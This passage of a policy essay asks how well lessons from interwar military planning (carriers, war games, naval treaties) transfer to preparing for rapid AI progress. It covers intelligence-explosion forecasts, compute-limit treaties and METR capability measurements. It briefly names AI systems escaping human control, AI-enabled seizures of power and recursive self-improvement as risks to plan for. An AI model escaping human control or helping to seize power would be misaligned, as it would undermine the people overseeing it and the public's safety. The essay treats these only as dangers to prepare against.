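Fourteen cases are too few to separate the effects of six features, and the cases are not independent. Six concern an American war with Japan, and many of the same officers worked on several of them. Changing two or three scores would change which features seem to matter most. Historians know how each case ended, so they may find more revision in plans that worked than in plans that failed.

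Even the results of this planning are open to dispute. *Rethinking the Technological Story of the Pacific Theater* (The Diplomat, 2020) reports James FitzSimonds's argument that historians have overstated the carrier's advantage over the battleship. He thinks the battleship remained central to naval power even in 1944 and 1945. If he is right, the American admirals who kept asking for battleships look wiser and the British less backward.

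Most of the theories also come from studying successes. Rosen left out innovations that turned out to be mistakes because, after an extensive search, he found no clear case of one in the American armed forces. The unescorted bombers over Schweinfurt look like one, but their later usefulness makes the case less clear. Isaacson and colleagues tested their ideas on three cases of successful innovation, in Israel's army, North Vietnam's army and the Chaco War of 1932–35 in South America. They admit that three cases are too few to confirm their framework. Studies like these cannot show whether failed forces also had bold senior officers and new career paths. Kuo chose a failure, which is an advantage, but he does not treat his German comparison as a direct test of his theory.

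Murray doubts that the interwar period is a good model for other periods. Its commanders had the First World War to learn from, had seen combat themselves, and faced fairly steady technological change. Forces preparing without those advantages might need different habits.

American wealth also makes the quality of planning harder to judge, because it could make up for many planning errors. *Passing the Baton* notes that the US Navy was far from dominating carrier warfare on the eve of the war, but by the summer of 1945 its carrier fleet was larger than all the others combined. According to Military Strategy Magazine, earlier historians emphasized this shipbuilding and the quality of late-war aircraft, while later ones paid more attention to the uncertain battles of 1942. The Navy had a mixed record in those battles, which are the better test of prewar planning because few of the new ships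 had arrived.

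## What the record can show about preparing for rapid AI progress

Murray doubts that the interwar years, when technology changed fairly steadily, are a good model for other periods. Some researchers now expect artificial intelligence to bring change many times faster than interwar planners faced, and want preparation to start at once. People on several sides of that debate cite the interwar record, so it matters how much of that record applies to AI.

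### A century of change in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI takes over the work of improving AI, so that each advance speeds up the next until AI far exceeds human abilities.

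MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a thought experiment that starts in the interwar years. If everything from 1925 to 2025 had happened in the decade after 1925, the Second World War would have lasted about seven months, and the atomic bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began. But people would not have thought any faster. They compare this to living through a century of normal change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

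Their forecast rests on an estimate that the amount of research AI can do grows at least 25-fold a year, as models become cheaper to run and companies add chips, while human research effort grows about 4 percent a year. Fitting a century of progress into a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold, because the easiest discoveries come first and extra researchers often duplicate each other's work. Even their conservative scenario has effort growing ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. They allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, but the forecast still depends on AI first matching people at nearly all research tasks.

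One reply is that people should focus on making advanced AI safe and then leave other problems to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems, such as searching for new drugs. But they think a small group might use AI to seize power before more capable AI could help prevent it. Rival countries may also be willing to share power only while neither knows which will win, and treaties take years to negotiate. They admit that AI could turn out to be no more important than the personal computer, but think little would be lost in that case by having done much of the preparation.

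### Who uses the interwar record

In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to examine how well people had planned for events decades ahead. One case was the chemist Svante Arrhenius, who modeled global warming well but badly underestimated how fast emissions would grow and expected the warming to do good. After a few such cases, MIRI reported that it could not yet draw confident conclusions. In the comments on JonahS (2013), *Can we know what to do about AI?*, Carl Shulman pointed out that many of the proposed cases were famous because the forecasts had been right or influential, so the ratio of successes to failures was "almost meaningless". Sinick thought this too strong, and Shulman agreed that differences between the successes and failures could still be interesting. The interwar cases have the same problem, since historians write most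 about the famous ones.

Writers on military AI have mostly drawn their examples from the successes. Owen Daniels, in *How revisiting naval aviation's lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation*, attributes the success of American carrier aviation to a definite enemy, realistic tests and Admiral Moffett's skill in the Navy's bureaucracy, though he also allows for luck. He recommends preparing against China in much the same way. His comparison with Japan is weaker. To show that Japanese leaders missed the carrier's value, he notes that the United States produced ninety carriers in 1942–43 and Japan seven, but those numbers depended more on shipbuilding capacity than on what leaders thought of carriers.

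*Midway to Milliseconds* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, presents the interwar war games as a model for training leaders to handle AI in war. The group wants Congress to fund a joint center for crisis simulation, partly because the Pentagon keeps poor records of its games and struggles to repeat them. But the paper credits games with producing War Plan Orange, when the best evidence is that one game in 1933 helped change the plan.

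In War Room, an Army War College publication, US Army officer Tom Spahr also recommends war games about future AI. He cites the lack of testing of American torpedoes as a warning, and blames it on international rules that restricted submarine attacks on merchant ships. But the rules allowed attacks on warships, which also required working torpedoes, so cost and safety are better explanations.

In a 2026 essay for the Hoover Institution, Friedman suggests filling today's war games with unmanned vehicles, cyber weapons and space systems, as Newport once filled its games with aircraft. He worries that secrecy about cyber weapons will keep fleet commanders from learning what those weapons can do. The essay does not mention AI. Another essay in the same collection describes Newport as using games "not to predict the future, but to build the future".

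In *The Case for Caution*, Plummer (2025) uses two later examples to argue against reorganizing the American armed forces around AI yet. In the 1950s, the US Army reorganized into "Pentomic" divisions designed for a nuclear battlefield. The new units were too small to fight for long, and Plummer writes that the change left the Army less ready for nearly a decade. In the 2000s, the Army planned new formations around automated vehicles, then canceled the program after spending tens of billions of dollars. Kuo makes the same argument about British armor in the interwar period.

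Shulman's warning applies to Plummer too, since a list of failed revolutions cannot show how often early reorganization fails. Plummer's evidence about AI is also a year old, a long time in this field. But he has a good point that success in offices with plentiful data does not show how a system will perform when an enemy is trying to deceive it.

### Naval treaties and limits on AI

Opponents of AI treaties often cite the Washington naval treaty. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that when Japan left, the other navies were organized around limits their rival no longer accepted. It recommends that the United States and China talk about AI but sign nothing binding, because "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage" to count.

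The history is weaker evidence against treaties than this suggests. Japan gave notice before it left, so the other powers had time to respond, and Congress had already kept the American navy below several of the limits. The treaty is better evidence that such agreements may not last. But rivals who distrusted each other did stop building their most important weapon for more than a decade, which is roughly what supporters of a pause in AI want.

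Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, use the Treaty of Versailles instead. Germany broke it, and other governments knew but did nothing effective. This is a serious objection because better inspection would not have helped. Versailles is a less exact precedent for a US-Chinese agreement, though, because the winners imposed it on Germany. Dodge and Hochberg also argue, in a section they say an AI model largely wrote, that treaties built on counting and capping weapons do not suit a general technology like AI. They would rather deny China advanced chips, but they admit that buyers already get around export controls, so their policy also depends on keeping track of hardware.

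In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre think a ban on all military AI is unworkable but that states might restrict some uses. They include the naval agreements of 1922, 1930 and 1936 in a long series of attempts to control new weapons. Many went wrong because the negotiators misjudged how the weapons would develop. For example, rules requiring submarines to surface before sinking a merchant ship exposed the submarines to attack. The later ban on blinding lasers avoided this problem by forbidding weapons designed to blind people rather than limiting a laser's power.

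To address the problem of counting software, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at MIRI, proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the computation used to train a model and check compliance by tracking AI chips. Because chips are physical objects, tracking them is more like counting ships than R Street's objection implies.

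Counting ships had limits too. American officers knew how many cruisers Japan had but not how far their torpedoes could run. With AI, the hardware inspectors can count could quickly become a poorer guide to what models can do. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given quality falls about threefold a year. After three years at that rate, a fixed limit on training computation would allow a model that would originally have needed 27 times the limit. The MIRI proposal also restricts dangerous AI research, which could slow this improvement, but compliance would be harder to verify than the number of chips.

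### Where the comparison is weakest

American naval planners could picture the fleet they would fight and the ocean they would cross. Daniels can recommend China as a similar focus because he is writing about military competition. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a much wider range of dangers, including AI systems that escape human control, new weapons, a seizure of power and problems nobody has yet imagined. The Rainbow plans are a better model for this than Orange because they covered several possible wars. But the planners could list the possible enemies and allies, and nobody has a similarly complete list of AI's dangers.

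The armed forces also owned most of what they were testing. The Navy could send its carriers on a mock attack against the Panama Canal and have hundreds of officers discuss the result. Private companies build the leading AI systems, and Daniels points out that the military is not at the cutting edge. Outsiders see only what the companies permit. The evaluation group METR studied how much AI speeds up AI research at the AI developer Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The closest interwar parallel may be the industrial mobilization plans, which depended on private firms and assumed more cooperation from them than the government got.

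The largest difference is speed. The US Navy held its 21 Fleet Problems over about 17 years. If technology advanced ten times as fast, they would have to fit into about 20 months, or roughly one a month, including the critiques and the changes that followed. Some delays might not shrink at all. General Craig thought it took two years to turn money into military power, and in that time technology would advance as far as it normally does in twenty years.

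Nobody has measured a tenfold acceleration in technology generally, but AI is improving very fast. METR tests AI models on tasks that it rates by how long they took people to do. In its earlier results, the length of the tasks that the best models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That is an eightfold increase each year, so an annual exercise would involve a very different system each time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated these results in November with much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

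Models are still better at coding, where answers are easy to check, than at tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America, AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Skeptics can reasonably say that choosing what to research is more like these tasks than like coding.

METR's study of Anthropic is more direct evidence of acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the study's finding that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times) as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. The study found that AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the increase. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI.) In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes that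 AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He still considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable", partly because a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress.

### Which lessons carry over

The record is good evidence for starting research, testing and training early, since neither British radar nor American carrier crews could have been ready within a few months. AI might speed up some of this work. For example, a computer could instantly score the gunfire that Newport's staff worked out by hand in their war games. But most historians think the games mainly benefited the officers who played them, and people cannot gain experience ten times faster. That is one of the strongest historical reasons for leaders to start practicing early.

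The case for committing early to a particular force or organization is much weaker, as Britain's experience with its first carriers suggests. Plummer and the supporters of early preparation disagree less on this than they seem to. He wants more field experiments now, and independent teams that try to break AI systems before the military buys them. MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly recommend measures that officials could change later, such as training civil servants to use AI.

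They also favor preparations that would help in many possible futures. *Planning and Preparedness*, from the policy institute RAND, uses the term "no regret" investments for a similar idea. Interwar planning did relatively well when it produced preparations of this kind. But preparations that look harmless can do harm, as when British hospitals emptied their beds too early in 1939.

Frequent revision is still a good idea, but people planning for AI may not have a decade for it. The through ticket did no harm because Japan did not attack while it was the plan. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a signal that the intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. An agreed signal could keep people from getting used to each small step, but it could also repeat the American industrial planners' mistake of relying on a single M-Day.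 Several smaller signals, each tied to a specific action, would reduce that risk.

The British casualty forecasts show the danger of basing many plans on one number, and METR's doubling time could easily become another such number. Outsiders have already checked it more than they checked the Air Staff's estimate of 50 casualties per ton of bombs. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The task lengths were less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3. He could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might also affect the doubling time.

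A good forecast also has to reach someone who can act on it. Chorev and Predd (2025) write in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that American leaders could foresee many of the trends behind recent crises but mostly failed to plan for the hardest outcomes. *Introducing Plan A*, a 2026 proposal for managing AI, adds that governments cannot react well unless they know what they are aiming for. American planners benefited from this in 1940 because Rainbow 4 was already defined. But Percival's forecast did not save Singapore, because he lacked the authority to act on it. Many of the people who would have to act on a warning about AI run competing private companies.
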